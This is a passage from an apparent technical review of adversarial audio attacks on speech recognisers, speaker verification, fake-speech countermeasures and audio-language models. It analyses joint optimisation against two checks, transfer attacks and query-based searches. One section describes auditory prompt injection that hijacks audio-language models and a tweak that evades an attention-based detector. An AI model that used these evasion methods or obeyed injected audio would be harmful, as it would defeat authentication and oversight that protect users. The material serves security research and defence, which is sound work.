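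The goals themselves need not conflict so strongly. Lowering the transcript loss concentrates probability on the target phrase, which tends to make the recogniser more confident, and this detector accepts recordings that the recogniser transcribes confidently. Pizarro and colleagues do not report the angle between the two gradients. They used only weighted sums and did not try orthogonal gradient steps, the stronger method from the work on images.

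### A speaker model and its spectrogram

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, found a much better trade-off for the attacker. They attacked speaker identification rather than transcription. The model identifies which of 2,484 known people is talking, and any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

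They argue that research has focused too much on what listeners can hear, since a defender can also inspect the stages between the microphone and the model. One of these stages computes the *spectrogram*, which records the strength of each frequency over time. Some attacks alter the spectrogram directly, and a single line of code can detect them because they break a symmetry that the full Fourier transform of any real sound must have.

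Another attack, which was not designed to withstand filtering, confined its noise to between 7 and 8 kHz, where hearing is less sensitive. It reduced the model's accuracy to 31 per cent, but a low-pass filter at 7 kHz raised accuracy to 79 per cent, and one at 6.5 kHz raised it to 92 per cent.

Travers and colleagues then designed an attack that takes the spectrogram into account. Within a limit ε on the largest change to any sample, it maximises

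$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(m(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\,\lVert\sigma(x)-\sigma(x+\delta)\rVert_2$$

where *m* is the speaker model, *y* is the true speaker, ℓ is the model's loss and σ computes the spectrogram. The first term makes the model wrong, and the second keeps the spectrogram close to the original. (The printed equation attaches λ to the speaker term, but the results treat λ = 0 as the ordinary attack, so λ must belong to the spectrogram term.)

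The experiment used 1,000 recordings, with 100 attack steps on each and λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. When the attack had cut the model's accuracy to 40 per cent, the joint version had half the spectral distortion of the ordinary one (6 dB less) but about 1.25 times the waveform distortion (about 2 dB more).

The best weight was 0.25. At 0.75 the spectral distortion increased, because so little of the objective concerned the speaker that the attack needed a much louder δ to fool the model, which also disturbed the spectrogram more. The joint attack also lost its advantage at larger budgets. The curves crossed once δ could change a sample by more than about 0.001, and eventually the ordinary attack was better on both measures.

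These figures give the rate of a trade-off, but not how much an attacker must give up to pass a detector. Travers and colleagues measured the distance between the altered spectrogram and the original, which a defender normally does not have. They did not run the joint attack against a working detector with a threshold and a false-positive rate. If a detector responded in proportion to that distance, halving the distance would let the attack pass a threshold twice as strict.

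#### What listeners noticed

Because the joint attack makes the waveform noisier, Travers and colleagues tested whether people would find it suspicious. They asked listeners whether a clip sounded normal for a voice-authentication service, which is an easier test for the attacker to pass than whether listeners can tell an altered clip from its original. Of 150 people recruited online, 119 passed the attention checks. Each heard six labelled examples and then rated 30 clips as normal, abnormal or unsure.

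At ε = 0.001, listeners rated the joint attack abnormal 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary attack. They rated both attacks normal at most 5 points less often than clean genuine clips, and at least 14 points more often than a random selection of genuine clips. The second comparison favors the attacks, because Travers and colleagues had chosen to attack recordings without much noise.

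When the joint attack's budget was 100 times larger, listeners called it abnormal 62 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for noisy genuine clips. They called commands hidden in songs abnormal 94 per cent of the time; few people would expect music on a line meant for checking someone's voice.

#### Without access to the model

The attack needs gradients through the speaker model and its spectrogram. To simulate an attacker without them, Travers and colleagues trained a substitute that works directly on the waveform, attacked it, and tested the results on two other speaker models. A single large gradient step transferred well enough to cut one model's accuracy from 93 per cent to zero, but the perturbation had to be 10 to 100 times (20 to 40 dB) larger than with full access. Taking 100 smaller steps made the transfer worse because the perturbation became more closely fitted to the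 substitute.

They then tried to limit changes to the spectrogram as well. The substitute has no explicit spectrogram, so they penalised changes in its internal layers instead. This reduced the disturbance inside the substitute but increased the spectral distortion in the target, and the attacker did better without the penalty. Fooling both models requires only that they make similar mistakes, but evading a check on an intermediate stage also requires the substitute to represent sound in much the same way as the target, which this substitute did not.

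### Detectors trained on examples of attacks

A defender can also collect attacks and train a classifier to recognise them. Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, using a small convolutional network. Its input was cepstral coefficients, which compactly describe the spectrum of each short frame. One dataset contained 900 examples of the 2018 attack on DeepSpeech, and the other 1,800 black-box attacks that a genetic algorithm made against a recogniser of single command words. Each dataset also contained as many genuine recordings as attacks.

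| Attacks in training | Accuracy on the 2018 attack | Accuracy on the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| Genetic attack | 48.8% | 98.4% |
| Both | 95.5% | 96.4% |

The network was very accurate on the kinds of attack it had been trained on, and its accuracy stayed above 99 per cent when the target phrases were new and of a different length. But a network trained only on the genetic attack did no better than guessing on the 2018 attack. With suitable training, the 2018 attack was the easier of the two to detect, even though its perturbations were smaller. Samizade and colleagues explain that these perturbations have a distinctive pattern, whereas the genetic algorithm's louder changes look more like ordinary noise.

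None of these attacks tried to evade the detector, so the study did not measure how much harder that would make the attack. An attacker with access to the detector's network could add the detector's score to the loss. On images, Carlini and Wagner evaded a detector of this general type with about 1 dB more distortion. DistriBlock's neural network was also trained on attack examples, and its average accuracy fell to 54 per cent under the joint attack.

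### Attention in audio-language models

Recent voice assistants often feed sound directly into a large language model. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 such models. In their scenario, a user asks about an audio file that an attacker has altered, and the model gives the attacker's chosen response instead of answering. When the attacker had access to the models' parameters, the attack worked on average 79 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the intended misbehaviour, on requests that had not been used to train it.

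The attack relies on *attention*, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Successful attacks drew more attention to the altered audio than failed ones did. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

$$\max(\kappa-W,\,0)$$

where *W* is the average attention that the response pays to the altered audio, and κ is the level the attacker wants. The term vanishes once *W* reaches κ, which they set at 0.015.

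Chen, Wang and colleagues tried several detectors. One masked part of the audio and measured how much the model's output scores changed. It achieved areas under the curve of only 0.71 to 0.85, and measuring the same change after WaveGuard's transformations worked less well. The team attributes the weak results partly to the model's overconfidence in the altered audio. DistriBlock assumes that an attack makes the model less certain, so its success on older recognisers may not carry over to these models.

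A detector based on attention worked much better. In every layer of the model, it subtracted the attention on the user's request from the attention on the audio, then passed a compressed version of the result to a linear classifier. Of the recordings it flagged, 98 per cent were attacks (a precision of 0.98), and it caught 93 per cent of the attacks (a recall of 0.93).

An attacker who knew about this detector could steer attention less strongly. Lowering κ from 0.015 to 0.01 reduced the detector's recall to 0.69 and its precision to 0.90, while attack success fell by at most 10 percentage points. If, for example, 90 per cent of attacks worked before the change and 80 per cent afterwards, and detection did not depend on whether an attack worked, the share that both worked and escaped detection would rise from about 6 to 25 per cent.

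If the classifier had stayed the same and had been tested on the same genuine recordings and the same number of attacks, catching fewer attacks would have lowered its precision only to about 0.97. The reported precision was lower, which suggests that Chen, Wang and colleagues retrained the classifier on the new attacks and that it still missed almost a third of them.

This was a mild adaptive attack. It changed one setting and did not include the detector's output in the loss, so a full joint optimisation might do better. The paper does not report how much louder the perturbation became, so the only known drawback for the attacker is a lower success rate.

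### Why the measured costs differ

The choice of optimiser accounts for more of the variation than any difference between detectors. On the Mandarin wav2vec model, bringing the same type of DistriBlock detector down to chance took 26.5 dB with one penalty and 0.3 dB with another. Comparing DistriBlock's headline figures with the 2 dB of Travers and colleagues would therefore be weak evidence of which check is stronger.

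The attackers also had different tasks. Travers and colleagues needed any wrong speaker, and could choose the budget at which accepting more noise in the waveform to get less in the spectrogram worked best. Pizarro and colleagues needed one exact phrase and a detector score equal to the average for genuine recordings. The results might have been closer if Travers and colleagues had required their spectrogram to be as typical of genuine recordings, or if Pizarro and colleagues had stopped at the detector's threshold.

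Some of the difference may still be real. In the audio-language models, the detector measures the attention that the attack depends on, so evading the detector weakens the attack. A better optimiser may reduce this conflict but perhaps not remove it. DistriBlock instead measures certainty, which an attacker can in principle increase while making the target phrase more probable.

There is evidence that evading detectors of this kind lowers the attack's segmental SNR by a few decibels on some recognisers. No quiet attack has yet succeeded on the two English recognisers with language models. It is unclear whether the language model makes them harder to attack or the optimiser failed. A joint attack that stops at the detector's threshold and includes the filtered transcript in its loss would help settle this.

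## Experiments with a check on the speaker or on fake speech

A telephone bank that lets customers log in by voice needs to check who is speaking and whether a person or a machine produced the sound. The models used for these checks detect a stranger's voice or traces of speech synthesis, not attacks on the speech recogniser. An attacker can still get past them by adding a perturbation to the recording. In some experiments, one recording had to pass both checks as well as a check on the wording.

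### How the speaker check works

Speaker verification software decides whether a recording comes from the person the caller claims to be. When a customer enrols, a model turns a sample of their speech into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that depends strongly on the voice and as little as possible on the words. The system stores this as the customer's voiceprint. At each login, it computes an embedding of the new recording, scores its similarity to the voiceprint, and accepts the caller if the score exceeds a threshold. *Closed-set identification* is the easier task of picking the most similar of several enrolled speakers, with no option to reject them all.

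Voice-cloning tools imitate the same qualities that the embedding measures, so a speaker check alone is weak against them. The system therefore adds a countermeasure, with its own score and threshold. Kamel and colleagues write the attack on the pair as a weighted-sum loss:

$$\min_\delta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cm}}(x+\delta)$$

Here *x* is a synthetic recording in the victim's voice. The first term falls as the recording becomes more similar to the victim's voiceprint, and the second falls as the countermeasure becomes more confident that the speech is genuine. The attack succeeds only if both scores exceed their thresholds:

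$$S_{\text{spk}}(x+\delta)>\tau_{\text{spk}}\quad\text{and}\quad S_{\text{cm}}(x+\delta)>\tau_{\text{cm}}$$

The two models often take different features of the sound as input. In *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, Kassis and Hengartner (2021) used a speaker model that takes cepstral coefficients and countermeasures that take a power spectrum, so a change to one model's input has no direct equivalent in the other's. They therefore carried both gradients back through the feature calculations to the waveform, where a single δ affects both models.

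Earlier attacks on countermeasures altered the spectrogram and then rebuilt the audio from it. Rebuilding can add the kind of machine-made artefacts that countermeasures detect. Kassis and Hengartner tried this method on three countermeasures. At one setting, the altered spectrograms fooled all three every time when fed in directly, but the rebuilt audio fooled them 59, 50 and nearly 100 per cent of the time.

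### One perturbation against both models

The main experiment used 20,000 synthetic recordings from ASVspoof 2019, a public collection for testing countermeasures. The table shows the share the models accepted when the attacker had full access to them. Each attack was optimised only against the checks in its row and could change no sample by more than 0.001.

| Checks to pass | Before the attack | After the attack |
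|---|---|---|
| Speaker model alone | 69.8% | 100% |
| Countermeasure alone (three models) | 5.2–10.9% | 99.99% |
| Speaker model and countermeasure | 1.2–9.1% | 99.99–100% |

With full access, then, having to pass both checks did not measurably lower the attacks' success rate. The table can't show whether it required a louder δ, because even the smallest budget Kassis and Hengartner tried gave almost complete success in every row. Measuring the added distortion would require budgets small enough that some of the attacks fail.

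Before the attack, multiplying the two separate rates did not reliably predict the joint rate. The product ranged from 3.6 to 7.6 per cent, depending on the countermeasure. The true joint rate was less than half the product for two of the countermeasures, but for the third it was 9.1 per cent, compared with a product of 7.6 per cent.

Kassis and Hengartner then attacked models that they treated as closed. They computed each perturbation on substitute models trained on other speakers. The substitute countermeasures also differed in design from the targets. The next table gives the joint success rates, averaged over six pairings of substitute and target.

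| Largest change to a sample | Countermeasure loss only | Speaker loss only | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26% | 22% | 37% |
| 0.003 | 30% | 41% | 44% |
| 0.005 | 31% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.007 | 30% | 41% | 45% |

The joint loss was clearly better than the speaker loss, which ignores the countermeasure, at the smallest budget, but hardly better at the larger ones. Against one target pair, the speaker loss alone succeeded 94 per cent of the time. Kassis and Hengartner explain that a cloned voice differs from the victim's real voice partly because of synthesis artefacts. Pulling the recording towards a genuine sample of the victim removes some of these artefacts, which also helps against the countermeasure. The two goals seem to be partly aligned here, which is a good reason to expect that pursuing both adds little difficulty for the attacker.

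The joint attack's success varied widely around these averages, from 3 to 91 per cent, depending on the models and the budget. Against the most resistant countermeasure, its best result was 34 per cent, at the smallest budget, and it never exceeded 5 per cent at the largest. The louder perturbations probably fitted the substitute model too closely to work on another. In a simulated internet phone call, with lossy compression and lost packets, the attack at the largest budget raised the success rate from 2–8 per cent to 10–37 per cent.

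To check whether the attack changed the wording, Kassis and Hengartner took 25 recordings that had already passed both target models and compared Google's transcripts from before and after the attack. Eighteen pairs matched exactly. They argue for a rate of 19 in 20, which excludes five recordings that nobody could understand in either version and counts as a match one pair in which the altered recording was transcribed more accurately. Because all 25 had passed the other checks, the matching rate can be multiplied by the joint rate, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. A match also shows only that the transcript stayed the same, not that it was the phrase a bank had asked for.

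The perturbations in these 25 recordings were quiet. Twenty online listeners tried to tell the altered versions from the unaltered fakes and were right 54 per cent of the time, which is consistent with guessing. Each attack took about four seconds to compute.

### Adding the wording check

Kassis and Hengartner's *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* targets all three checks from the outset: the speaker model, the countermeasure and a test that the caller repeated a random phrase. Most of the attack is a fixed sequence of signal-processing steps that hide cues countermeasures rely on, such as unnaturally empty silences. Only the last step optimises a perturbation, using a substitute speaker model.

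The researchers tested the attack on 474 synthetic recordings that they had chosen by ear for quality. After the attack, 12 to 66 per cent of the recordings passed the countermeasure, depending on which of 14 was used, and 65 to 100 per cent passed the speaker model, depending on which of five was used. One of the speaker models was a commercial product, Amazon Connect Voice ID. It had no countermeasure at the time, so the researchers paired it with countermeasures themselves. Amazon added one after the researchers reported their findings, but the researchers did not test it.

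For each pair of models, Kassis and Hengartner measured the joint rate directly by counting how many of the same recordings passed both. They only estimated the effect of the wording check. They tried it on just 25 recordings, with success rates of 76 per cent for Google's recogniser and 96 per cent for Microsoft's, and multiplied every joint rate by the average, 86 per cent. They also assumed that repeated attempts succeed or fail independently.

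The main result, a 99 per cent success rate within six attempts, depends on both assumptions. For the pair with the highest success rate, 65.8 per cent of the recordings passed both models. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 56.6 per cent for one attempt, and the chance that at least one of six independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.434⁶, or 99.3 per cent. If the attack kept failing for the same victims, further attempts would help much less, and in the worst case the success rate would stay at 57 per cent.

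Undoing these two multiplications gives the joint rates for the other pairs. The table lists the results for five of the countermeasures combined with Voice ID, which on its own accepted 65.3 per cent of the attacks.

| Countermeasure | Passed countermeasure | Product of the two rates | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 17.9% | 11.7% | 1.9% |
| RawDarts | 15.8% | 10.3% | 3.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 11.6% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
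| MCG | 65.8% | 43.0% | 39.9% |
| SSNET | 61.8% | 40.4% | 47.0% |

With LCNN, the joint rate is only a sixth of the product. Recordings that got past this countermeasure were much less likely than average to match the victim's voice. The attack may have changed those recordings the most, damaging the voice as it hid the signs of synthesis. (The paper names RawDarts with Voice ID as the strongest combination, at 8.1 per cent within three attempts, but its own table gives 4.9 per cent for LCNN with Voice ID.)

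When the attacker used a largely fixed method, some second checks reduced success far more than independent checks would have. In the 2021 white-box experiment, where the attacker optimised against both models, the same kind of pairing gave no protection. The conflict between the checks may therefore come from the attacker's method rather than from the models.

### Other attacks on the pair

Kamel and colleagues describe several further attacks, but few of their results are joint success rates. ABTN is a network trained on both losses to produce perturbations. It raised the equal error rate by 27 to 51 percentage points, but this increase does not show what share of recordings would pass two fixed thresholds. SMIA, an attack by Kamel's own group, alters frequencies that people cannot hear and got past combined defences 82 per cent of the time. The survey gives no success rates for SMIA against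 each check alone, so it is unclear how much harder it is to pass both than to pass one. Kamel and colleagues also warn that a telephone line may filter out the frequencies SMIA relies on.

Two of the attacks use filters instead of a separate perturbation for each recording. *Malafide* is a fixed filter that helps any synthetic recording get past a countermeasure. *Malacopula* is a nonlinear filter that makes synthetic speech more closely resemble the victim's voiceprint. Each targets one of the two checks, and the survey doesn't report how often recordings altered by either filter pass both.

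### A recogniser and a speaker model

A smart speaker may act on a command only if it understands the words and recognises its owner. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, attack a pair of this kind with a *universal* perturbation, a single δ that the attacker computes once and adds to any recording. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{hear}}$$

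under a limit on the largest change to any sample. The first term rewards a chosen target phrase, the second rewards a chosen target speaker, and the third penalises sound above the threshold of hearing, as in Qin and colleagues' attack. The weights are λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = 0.003.

They optimised δ on one recogniser (a small version of Whisper) and three speaker models. The speaker models' losses run on different scales, so one of them could dominate the sum. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues keep a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of each model's loss *L*, and replace *L* with

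$$\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

If μ is 2.0 and σ is 0.5, a loss of 2.5 becomes 1 and a loss of 1.8 becomes 0, so a loss below its recent average contributes nothing to that step. The cutoff is this average rather than the threshold for passing the check, so a speaker model that δ has not yet fooled can drop out of the sum because its loss is falling. The normalisation applies only among the speaker models, so the balance between the voice and the words still depends on the fixed weight λ₁.

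Sun and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on every recording against Whisper and DeepSpeech 2, and on 60 to 84 per cent of recordings against three commercial recognisers. Against six speaker models, three of which were not used in the optimisation, it succeeded at least 99.9 per cent of the time. They also removed each term of the loss in turn. The table gives their averages, with sound quality estimated by a model on a scale from 1 to 5.

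| Terms in the loss | Success on recognisers | Success on speaker models | SNR | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, hearing | 23.6% | 82.1% | 3.3 dB | 2.4 |
| Recogniser, hearing | 50.0% | 25.9% | −3.0 dB | 1.3 |
| Recogniser, speaker | 86.0% | 100% | −7.0 dB | 1.6 |
| All three | 85.6% | 99.9% | −7.0 dB | 1.6 |

The drop from −3 to −7 dB means that the full attack used 4 dB more noise than the noisier of the two attacks. Some of that extra noise may have gone into disrupting the recognisers more often, rather than into combining the attacks, because the full attack disrupted them 86 per cent of the time and the version without the speaker loss only 50 per cent. A fair comparison would use the noise levels at equal success rates.

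In the second row, an attack that ignored the speaker hit the target 26 per cent of the time, although a random choice among the 81 enrolled speakers would hit it only about 1 per cent of the time. An older attack on recognisers, which also had no information about the target speaker, hit the same target 59 per cent of the time on one speaker model. Loud noise may push all voices towards one region of some models' embedding space, and this target may lie near that region.

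### What DUAP establishes

Sun and colleagues use a loss that targets a chosen phrase, but they count the attack on a recogniser as successful when at least half the characters differ from the original transcript. They do not report how often the target phrase came out. The results therefore show garbled speech, which would fail a wording check. They say a voice-control system acts only when it transcribes the command correctly and verifies the speaker, so a system with both checks would reject most of these recordings. An attacker who wanted the system to reject its owner would only need to make one check fail.

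The speaker results come from closed-set identification among the 81 enrolled voices. The altered recording succeeds if it is more similar to the target than to any of the other 80 speakers, and it doesn't have to reach a verification threshold. A recording dominated by noise could therefore be closest to the target and still be too unlike any real person's voice to pass verification.

Sun and colleagues also measured the two success rates on different recordings. They tested the speech recognisers on 150 clips of read audiobooks and the speaker models on 800 clips from another collection. Nobody has shown that the same altered clip fooled both kinds of model. This gap matters less because the success rates were high. If the speaker result held on the audiobook clips, almost every clip that garbled the transcript would also match the target speaker.

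Sun and colleagues argue that the goals are compatible because the two gradients are nearly orthogonal, with cosines concentrated around zero. Random directions in so many dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal, with cosines typically spread only about 0.004 around zero for four seconds of audio. The measurement is evidence against strong gradient conflict, but it is weak support for the paper's explanation that recognisers and speaker models rely on largely separate features of speech. It also applies only to small steps, and the finished perturbation is larger than the speech itself.

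A perturbation that large contradicts the claim of imperceptibility. At an SNR of −7 dB, it has about five times the power of the speech, and the estimated quality is 1.6 out of 5. DUAP is still less noisy than two earlier universal attacks on recognisers, which had SNRs of −10 and −22 dB. The hearing penalty contributes little to this, since removing it lowered the SNR by less than 0.1 dB and barely changed the quality score.

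### When changing the words changes the voice

An attacker who has a genuine recording of the victim saying something harmless may want a speech recogniser to transcribe it as a command. The unaltered recording already passes the speaker check, so the attacker only needs a perturbation that changes the transcript without making the recording fail that check.

Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, measured how much an attack on the speech recogniser alone changes the speaker's voice. They applied the 2018 method to DeepSpeech, using one clip from each of 109 speakers and 16 target phrases. They then compared each altered clip with its original using two speaker models, with thresholds set so that 1 in 1,000 comparisons between different speakers would count as a match.

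| Target phrase | Still matched, ECAPA model | Still matched, ResNet model |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 100% | 100% |
| "open the door" | 100% | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 97% | 98% |
| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 91% | 98% |
| A 19-word sentence with many consonant clusters | 44% | 72% |

For the short commands, the attack on the recogniser passed the speaker check without being designed to, so the second check made the attack no harder. The attack often failed the speaker check with the longest phrases. Dar and colleagues call this effect *identity drift* and link it to phrase length and to particular sounds, such as fricatives (*f*, *s*, *sh*).

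Louder perturbations also caused more drift, and longer targets generally need louder perturbations, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of the sounds from the effect of the noise. The number of clips behind each figure also fell, from 109 for the short commands to 81 for the 19-word sentence.

An altered clip is easier to match with its own original than with a voiceprint made from a different recording, as in a real login, so match rates in real logins may be lower. However, an attacker who knew about the speaker check could add its loss to the objective, and none of these attacks did. Because they ignored the speaker check, their failures on long phrases don't show how hard it is to beat.

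### When changing the words fools the detector

The wording of a sentence can also affect an acoustic detector's score. In *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) got synthetic speech past countermeasures by changing the words, without perturbing the audio. Their method finds the words that most affect the detector's score, replaces them with near-synonyms, synthesises the new sentence and tests it. It accepts a replacement only if the part of speech stays the same and the sentence keeps a similar meaning, according to a language model.

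Across three open-source detectors and nine synthetic voices, between 0 and 92 per cent of the fakes that a detector had originally caught got past it once altered, depending on the detector and the voice. With speech from OpenAI's synthesiser, one commercial detector's accuracy fell from 95 to 32 per cent. (The 95 is from the results table; the abstract gives 100.) A second commercial detector missed at most 4 per cent of the altered fakes, but Nguyen and colleagues caution that it also labels much genuine speech as fake, which makes its resistance less impressive.

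They suggest that the detectors learned a bias from the ASVspoof 2019 training set, where the fake recordings have longer and more complex transcripts than the genuine ones. That explanation doesn't fit their own results well. A detector with that bias should be more likely to label a sentence fake when it is more complex, but replacements that made a sentence more complex tended to make it look genuine. The stronger predictor was how tightly a detector's internal representation grouped recordings of the same synthetic voice, and the attack rarely worked where the grouping was nearly perfect.

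This attack defeats the acoustic detector because the attacker is free to choose the words. A system that requires a fixed passphrase, or a random phrase that the caller must repeat exactly, would remove that freedom. This is an inference, as Nguyen and colleagues did not test such a system. If it is right, checking the wording also protects the acoustic detector, and the two checks together are stronger than either would suggest on its own. A check that only looks for an instruction, such as a request to transfer money, would leave the attacker many ways to phrase it. Even with an exact phrase, an attacker could synthesise the same words repeatedly, with different voices or rhythms, and submit the version most likely to pass.

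### Challenges during a call

D-CAPTCHA, which Yasur and colleagues proposed in 2023, screens phone calls for cloned voices by asking the caller to do something that real-time cloning software handles badly, such as humming a tune. The response must arrive in time, sound real, contain the requested task and match the voice in the rest of the call. A fake that performs the task badly fails one of these checks, and an attacker who switches to their own voice to perform it may fail the voice match.

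Unlike an additional model, the time limit caps the computation the attacker can do after learning the task, so a slow joint optimisation fails even if a suitable perturbation exists. The four seconds that Kassis and Hengartner needed might fit within a generous limit. A universal perturbation or a fixed filter needs no optimisation during the call, but it would have to work on humming as well as on speech.

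*D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) showed that the original system was vulnerable to perturbations computed on other models. It then trained the fake-speech detector and the task classifier on attacked recordings, which made both more resistant. As with the image detectors trained this way, testing with weak attacks could overstate the improvement.

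## Experiments with attackers who cannot see inside the models

Most of the joint attacks so far relied on gradients from at least one model. An attacker who phones a bank or sends audio to a commercial speech service cannot get gradients, and must either query the system repeatedly or build the recording on other models and hope it transfers. A second check should make both methods harder, but few black-box experiments have included one.

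### What a single answer leaves out

Suppose a system answers only "accepted" or "rejected", and an attacker's recordings pass its first check 40 per cent of the time and its second 30 per cent of the time, independently. Of every 100 recordings, 12 pass both checks, 28 fail only the second, 18 fail only the first and 42 fail both. The attacker sees 88 identical rejections and cannot tell which 46 of them failed only one check. Separate answers from the two checks would give the attacker 1.85 bits of information per query, compared with 0.53 from the single answer.

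Many systems could also reveal which check a recording failed, through separate messages such as "Please repeat the phrase" and "We could not verify your voice". If the second check runs only after a recording passes the first, a slower rejection shows that the recording passed the first check. An operator can keep attackers from learning from either the wording or the timing by giving the same message after the same total delay for every rejection.

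The 12 per cent figure assumes that transfer to the recogniser and transfer to the detector are independent. If 40 per cent of recordings built on other models transfer to the recogniser and 30 per cent to the detector, the share that transfers to both can be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, an attacker who submits a fresh recording each time needs about three attempts on average. At 12 per cent the average is about eight, and at zero the attack never succeeds. The two rates can also differ widely for one attack. Travers and colleagues' perturbations transferred to other speaker models, but their attempt to limit changes to the spectrogram did not.

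An attacker who sees only a single accept-or-reject answer can still search. One method starts from a recording that the system accepts, such as a plainly spoken command, and moves it towards harmless audio for as long as the system keeps accepting it. Adding a second check doesn't change the method, but it can increase the number of queries. At a single flat boundary, half of all small random changes keep the recording acceptable. Where two boundaries meet, the share is a quarter if the directions that help the two checks are at right angles, and about 7 per cent if they are 154 degrees apart. To collect 100 accepted changes, the attacker would need about 200 queries at the single boundary, 400 with the directions at right angles, and 1,400 with them 154 degrees apart. For a voice login, the attacker may have no accepted recording to start from, because finding one is the goal of the attack.

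### Five attacks and their goals

Khare and colleagues (2018) used an evolutionary attack that scored each altered recording by its transcript and its similarity to the original sound. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) removed faint parts of a recording until a recogniser made mistakes. The attack is usually called Kenansville because one recogniser transcribed "no evil" that way. TAINT, which Liu, Yu and colleagues describe in *When Evil Calls*, sends a hidden command through an internet call. In *KenKu*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) hid commands in songs or noise. In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues changed the rhythm and intonation of a sentence instead of adding noise.

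All five attacks balanced passing one of the system's checks against a goal for what a listener would hear. None of them included a detector in its objective. The table gives the details for the four attacks that came after Khare and colleagues'.

| Attack | Output wanted | Second goal in the search | Cost per recording | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenansville, Abdullah and colleagues | Any wrong transcript | Remove as little sound as possible | At most 15 queries | One, tested afterwards |
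| TAINT, Liu and colleagues | A chosen phrase | Quiet perturbation | Under 1,500 queries | None in the search |
| KENKU, Wu and colleagues | A chosen phrase | Small perturbation (song version) | About 30 seconds (song version) | Four defences, tested afterwards |
| SMACK, Yu and colleagues | A chosen phrase or speaker | Natural-sounding speech | 1,157 queries for a phrase, 848 for a speaker (averages) | Two, tested afterwards |

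### Where the queries go

Kenansville takes little effort because the attacker has to find only one number, a threshold. The attack splits a recording into components, for instance by frequency, discards those weaker than the threshold, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. It raises the threshold if the transcript is still correct and lowers it to restore some quality if the transcript is wrong. Abdullah and colleagues argue that recognisers depend on weak components that people ignore. Because the attacker controls only the threshold, the method can't force a chosen phrase.

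TAINT needs more queries because it has to keep one exact phrase. Liu and colleagues minimise

$$L(\delta)=\begin{cases}\lVert\delta\rVert & \text{if } T(H(x+\delta))=t\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *H* is the effect of the call on the sound, *T* is the transcript and *t* is the target phrase. They start from a mixture that already produces the phrase, test small random changes, and average the results into an estimate of the gradient. Against Google's speech service, the attack succeeded nearly every time through five calling applications, at an average SNR of 16.7 dB.

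In principle, an attacker could add "and the detector accepts" to the condition in the first line without changing the method. Liu and colleagues did not include a detector, so their count of 1,500 queries is a baseline for passing the speech-recognition check alone. They put an earlier evolutionary attack at 300,000 queries, which would cost up to 1,200 dollars for a ten-second recording. At the same price per query, 1,500 queries would cost 6 dollars. Even if adding the detector required ten times as many, the attack would still be affordable at 60 dollars, although a service that limits or monitors repeated queries could stop it.

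The call adds a constraint. An earlier attack that also uses only the transcript had reached an SNR of 15.3 dB without a call, but reached only 9.4 dB when Liu and colleagues ran it through Zoom. The perturbation was nearly 6 dB louder, although the 15.3 dB figure comes from the original paper's experiments. Liu and colleagues tried seven other attacks over Zoom, of which six failed on all ten attempts and one succeeded once. These results only suggest how much difficulty a detector might add, since a call distorts the recording but doesn't accept or reject it.

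SMACK reduces the number of queries it needs by measuring how close a wrong transcript sounds to the target. "Back" and "ok" are both two spelling edits from "book", but "back" is closer in pronunciation. A speech generator rebuilds the sentence from a list of numbers that control its rhythm and intonation. The attack adjusts these numbers, first with a genetic algorithm and then with estimated gradients. An earlier attack that adds noise needed 9,620 queries on average in a test on 100 pairs of recordings and target phrases. SMACK produced the exact phrase in 85 per cent of attempts across five recognisers and took about eight minutes per recording.

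Yu and colleagues assume that someone attacking a speaker system sees the similarity score as well as the decision, and they use both to estimate the hidden threshold. The attacker raises the estimate if the system rejects a recording that scored above it, and lowers the estimate if the system accepts one that scored below it. A hidden countermeasure would disrupt this procedure, because the system might reject a recording with a high speaker score for sounding synthetic, and the attacker would then raise an estimate that was already correct. A later acceptance at a score below the raised estimate would reveal the mistake, but only after more queries.

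KENKU uses no answers from the target while it optimises. Its song version minimises

$$\lVert C(x+\delta)-C(y)\rVert_2+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

where *x* is the song, *y* is a synthetic voice speaking the command, and *C* computes cepstral coefficients, which many recognisers take as input. The first loss stands in for the recogniser. Wu and colleagues query the real service only to set λ and to test the finished recording. They find λ by repeatedly halving a range from 10 to 100, lowering it if too many attacks fail and raising it if the perturbation is too obvious.

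This works because a smaller λ reliably raises success against a recogniser alone. With a hidden detector, a rejection could mean that λ is too large for the recogniser or too small for the detector, so the attacker wouldn't know whether to lower or raise it. Unless the recogniser and detector gave separate rejection messages, the attacker would have to try values across the whole range.

### Detectors tested after the attack

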